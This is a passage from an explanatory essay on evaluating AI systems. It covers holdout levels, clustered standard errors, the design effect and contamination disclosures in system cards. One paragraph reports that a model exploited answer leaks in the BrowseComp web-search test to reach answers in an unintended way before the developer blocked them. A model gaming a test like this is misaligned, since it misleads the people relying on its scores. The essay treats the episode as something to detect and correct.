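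The company fine-tunes five copies of the model on training sets of equal size. One training set shares the test's templates, databases and semester. The other four leave out the templates, the databases, both, or everything from that semester. All five copies then take the same test. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Level | Fine-tuning data | Pretraining data | Score when shared, % | Score when new, % | Gap | Groups in the test |
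|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Held out | Held out | – | 88 | – | 600 questions |
| Template | Tested both ways | Unknown | 88 | 70 | 18 | 60 templates |
| Task family | Shared | Shared | – | – | – | 1 family (look-ups) |
| Target | Tested both ways | Held out (private databases) | 88 | 74 | 14 | 12 databases |
| Environment | Shared | Held out (the company's own harness) | – | – | – | 1 harness |
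| Time | Tested both ways | Held out | 88 | 87 | 1 | 1 semester |
| Template and target together | Tested both ways | As above | 88 | 52 | 36 | 60 templates, 12 databases |

The score that matches the company's claim is 52%, although a random split would have produced about 88%. Performance when both levels are new needs its own test, because the separate gaps may not add up to the combined loss. Here they add up to 32 points, but the system loses 36 when both levels are new. The combined loss can also be smaller than the sum. In the drug-binding results on the Davis dataset, the error rose by 0.46 for a new drug and 0.17 for a new protein, but by only 0.43 when both were new.

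The company can't make claims about questions outside the look-up family or about a different harness, because it has no evidence on either. The one-point gap for time comes from a single semester, so it gives little idea of how much later semesters might vary. The template gap may also be too small, since the table's entry for pretraining is "unknown".

### Error bars for grouped questions

A report should state the number of groups because questions from the same group, such as a template, tend to succeed or fail together. The within-group correlation r measures the strength of this tendency. If r is 0, results on two questions from the same group are no more alike than results on two questions from different groups. If r is 1, a system gets either all of a group's questions right or all of them wrong.

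Let σ² be the variance of a single result. The total score of m questions from one group has a variance of

mσ² · (1 + (m − 1)r),

because each question's result varies together with the results of the m − 1 others. A test of n questions in groups of m therefore carries about as much information as

n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent questions. This is the effective sample size. Survey statisticians call the divisor the design effect, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, credits to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling.

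Ban, Zhu and colleagues (2027), in *FormStruct-Bench*, describe a benchmark that tests how well models recover the structure of forms such as tax returns and visa applications. They annotated 70 form templates by hand and generated 100 filled-in forms from each. They split the data by template, with 49 for training, 10 for validation and 11 for testing. The test therefore has 1,100 forms from 11 templates. With an assumed r of 0.3, they are worth

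1,100/(1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 36

independent forms. If a model got 80% of the forms right, the standard error would be about 6.7 points instead of 1.2. Generating 1,000 forms from each template would raise the effective size only to about 37, while 50 forms from each of 22 templates would raise it to 70.

The result depends heavily on r, which varies widely between benchmarks. Qiu measured an r of about 0.74 for questions from the same GSM-Symbolic template, using a small mathematics model and averaging over 16 attempts at each question. The value was only about 0.037 for tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each rule, reports an average of 0.90 across 30 models. Its questions provide only as much information as 127 to 133 independent ones, which widens a 95% confidence interval from ±1.2 to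 ±7.5 points.

| Within-group correlation r | Source of the value | Effective size of 1,100 items in 11 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.037 | Repositories in SWE-bench Verified | 236 |
| 0.3 | Assumed | 36 |
| 0.74 | Templates in GSM-Symbolic | 15 |
| 0.90 | Rules in *DiagnosticIQ* | 12 |

Error bars reflect only the variation from drawing other templates like these. Ban and colleagues note that government and immigration forms make up 26.5% of the training templates but none of the test templates. The test templates all have four to six regions, while the training templates have one to eight. They therefore limit their conclusions to the kinds of form in the test. The split matters mainly for the two models they fine-tuned. They tested 14 other systems without fine-tuning them, and those systems may have seen some of the blank forms in pretraining because the templates came from the web and public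 datasets.

Clustered standard errors avoid having to assume a value for r, because they use the test results themselves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted them from the social sciences. If s̄ is the average score and sᵢ is the score on question i, the clustered standard error is approximately

(1/n) · √[Σ over groups of (Σ over the group's questions of (sᵢ − s̄))²].

A clustered standard error adds the deviations within each group before squaring the total, so it is larger when questions in the same group tend to be answered correctly or incorrectly together. Suppose a test has 50 templates with 10 questions each. A system gets all 10 questions right on half of the templates and 4 right on the other half, for an average of 70%. Each template is 3 correct answers above or below the average of 7, so the standard error is √(50 × 3²)/500, or 4.2 points. Treating the 500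 questions as independent would give 2.0 points.

In Miller's results from real models, clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions.

The same formula works for a holdout gap when both versions of the system answer the same questions, with sᵢ as the difference between their scores on question i. This usually gives a smaller error than treating the two scores as unrelated, because a question that is hard for one version is often hard for the other.

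If a system makes no errors, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too optimistic. With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the design effect to safety tests, whose prompts often come from a few templates and their paraphrases. With 25 prompts per family and an r of only 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the actual number of prompts. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the upper limit would therefore be about 1%, not 0.3%, although using an effective size in this formula is an approximation.

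Clustered standard errors come out too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 groups. It puts the false-alarm rate at 8–12% with 11 to 20 groups, for a test designed to have a rate of 5%. A common alternative is to resample whole groups at random many times and measure how much the score varies. The Python library in *evalci* (2026) does this automatically, but the method has the same weakness. Qiu found that 95% intervals made this way contained the true score 93% of the time with 20 templates and 85% with 10. When all the tasks came from a single repository, the intervals never contained the true score, because there was no second repository to resample.

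How much the number of groups matters also depends on the claim. In Qiu's variance formula, the part that comes from differences between groups includes the factor 1 − t/T, where t is the number of groups tested and T is the number in the pool. Someone who only wants a system's score on the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified can test all 12, which makes this part zero. For a claim about repositories in general, T is very large, so the factor is nearly 1.

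### Separate reporting in practice

Some recent papers already report results separately for several kinds of holdout. In *LeAct*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain and imitate the choices of experts such as poker-playing programs, and tested it on three held-out sets. The table compares their method with expert iteration, a standard method of training a model on its own best attempts. For the poker games, the measure is the distance between the model's choices and the expert's, so lower is better. For the robot tasks, the measure is the share of cubes placed correctly.

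| Held-out cases | LeAct | Expert iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Random situations in Flop Hold'em, a form of poker | 0.0019 | 0.0053 |
| Situations with card ranks absent from training, in Leduc Hold'em, a simpler form | 0.716 | 2.071 |
| Cube-stacking tasks that no model supplying demonstrations had fully solved | 57.8% | 43.6% |

LeAct did better on all three, which is stronger evidence than a single average would be. But the rows can't show which kind of novelty is hardest, because they come from different games and tasks, and Yang and colleagues warn against comparing scores across games.

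The Leduc game offers a rough comparison. LeAct's distance from the expert was 0.037 after training on the whole game and 0.716 on the held-out ranks. Training on the whole game included the test situations, so this difference combines the effects of new ranks and new instances. Holding out random Leduc situations as well would separate the two. The cube-stacking tasks were chosen because other models had failed them, which also made the test harder. Yang and colleagues also report each method's results from the training round with the best evaluation result. If that round was chosen using the held-out cases, the scores are slightly too optimistic.

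Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, makes a more general proposal for systems that read invoices, bank statements and similar documents. It is a theoretical paper with no test results. Lonkar asks for at least three test sets, which contain:

- new documents from known template families
- documents from new templates or new institutions
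- documents from a later period or with different scanning conditions

Lonkar also wants separate scores for known and unseen templates, and a reporting card that explains how the benchmark's makers grouped documents and checked for contamination. This would prevent most of the confusion in the example with Systems A and B. But two of the three sets can still mix levels. A new bank often brings both new templates and new customers, and a later period may bring new scanners. A benchmark that follows the proposal should also record which of these changed.

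*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) tests QueryProof, an agent that answers business questions from a database and should decline or ask for clarification when a question has no single correct answer. The 80 test tasks come from 10 template families that do not occur in the development data. QueryProof, which uses a seven-billion-parameter model, responded correctly on 53.7% of the tasks, compared with 30.0% for a larger model without the agent's rules and checks.

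Resampling single tasks gives this 23.7-point lead a 95% interval of 11.2 to 37.5 points. Resampling whole families widens the interval to −12.5 to 56.2 points, which includes zero. Lee had committed in advance to the task-level interval and kept it as the main result, but reported both and concluded that the size of the lead is poorly determined. The wider interval is also unreliable because it is based on only ten families.

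Lee also reports scores for each type of task, which show where the lead comes from.

| Type of task | Tasks | QueryProof, % | Larger model, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard question | 32 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Ambiguous question | 16 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Question the database can't answer | 16 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Renamed or retired column | 8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Request for a prohibited action | 8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

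The systems were equally good on standard questions. In a company where 90% of questions are standard and the rest follow the proportions in the table, QueryProof's lead would shrink from 23.7 points to about 4.

The 16 ambiguous tasks came from only two families, both about online shopping. They all used terms that the company had never defined, so they didn't test the agent's main method for handling ambiguity, which is for terms with two definitions.

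Lee also found that test material had reached the agent during development. Five phrases in the agent's hand-written list of synonyms occurred nowhere in the development or validation questions but matched all 16 ambiguous test tasks. Lee deleted them before the test but points out that this can't undo other design decisions made with knowledge of the test. Lee calls the result "a single frozen evaluation with disclosed prior exposure". The accurate entry for these families in the reporting table above would be "partly shared", even though the split kept every family on one side.

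### What system cards disclose

Developers publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks, with most major releases. Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each have a section on decontamination. Some published checks show what was new in a test, but they mainly concern instances and dates.

Anthropic later corrected Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, in a new version of the model's system card. An improved check had found 11 problems where the model used leaks to reach an answer in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

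Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview goes further, according to two pages of notes on it. *Section 6* reports that most question-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, were in the training data, so Anthropic also used rewritten questions. All the models scored slightly higher on these. Anthropic left out another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't resolve the contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* reports that Mythos Preview kept its lead on SWE-bench however strictly Anthropic filtered out tasks the model might have memorised.

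The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a test held out at the level of time, the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), a commentary on the card, reports a score of 96.7, up from 69.3 for the previous model. The exam opened on 21 March, after the training data ended, so the commentary rules out contamination. That is right for copies of the questions, but the model had very probably seen the same task families in older olympiads. The exam also has only six problems.

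A card could make this clear with one line per benchmark, such as "instance and date held out, task family shared". Practice on other problems of the same family raised scores on the murder mysteries by about 20 points, and none of the checks above would detect such practice.

### Objections to separate figures

Each of the six levels can be shared or new, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Most are impossible or pointless, which leaves the 24 counted at the start. The claim narrows these further. If it spans k levels that can vary independently, the procedure above needs only k + 2 tests: one with all k levels shared, one for each level with only that level new, and one with all k levels new. Three levels therefore need five tests instead of eight, but the three combinations with exactly two new levels remain untested. If the system fails badly when all three levels are new, readers can't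 tell from the results whether two particular levels were enough to cause the failure.

Having few groups is harder to deal with than having many combinations. Testers who can choose how to divide a fixed number of questions should use more groups with fewer questions in each. In Qiu's experiment, the standard deviation of a 100-question score was 9.2 points with 10 templates, 3.9 with 50 and 2.7 with 100. Increasing the number of questions per template from 5 to 10 would have reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

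When more groups aren't available, testers can estimate r from earlier systems' results or a pilot study and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)r). With this correction, Qiu's 95% intervals contained the true score 93–98% of the time on the GSM-Symbolic tests that reused templates, but coverage was as low as 76% when a question counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) instead favours a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. With very few groups, the model's result will depend heavily on the tester's assumptions about how much groups differ.

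Testers should also publish every group's result. If rises and falls were equally likely, scores in six independent groups would all rise or all fall about 3% of the time, and scores in five groups about 6% of the time. A fall in all six groups can therefore be enough to show that a loss is real, but not to predict its size in a seventh. None of these methods helps if the groups were picked by hand and differ from the ones that users will bring.

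Many entries in the table are "unknown" because the training data is secret. Developers could fill in some of them without publishing the data, by searching it for a tester's templates, families and targets and reporting only whether each one occurs. An outside auditor with access could repeat the search. Without such help, testers can still ensure that the instance and date, and often the target, are held out by writing new questions about private databases or code. The task family remains the least certain entry, because even a search of the data can miss related tasks. While an entry is "unknown", a small gap at that level proves little, and further testing of the finished model cannot change that.

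Buyers often want a single score, which they can get by weighting each score by the proportion of their own questions it applies to. A university that expects 30% of its questions to follow known templates would get 55.0% for System A and 66.6% for System B, and should choose B. Lonkar recommends this weighting when the proportions are known, and otherwise advises reporting each score and a plain average instead of inventing proportions.

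A buyer may also need a minimum at each level, because in any average a high score at one level can offset a failure at another. Lonkar proposes passing a system only if the upper confidence limit on each critical kind of error is below a preset maximum. A buyer could apply the same rule to levels and require, say, at least 50% on new templates. System A would then fail, whatever its average. But a pass mark doesn't show how far a system exceeds it, and a weighted average becomes outdated when users start asking different questions. If a buyer knows neither the mix nor the minimum, the scores of A and B don't determine which is better.
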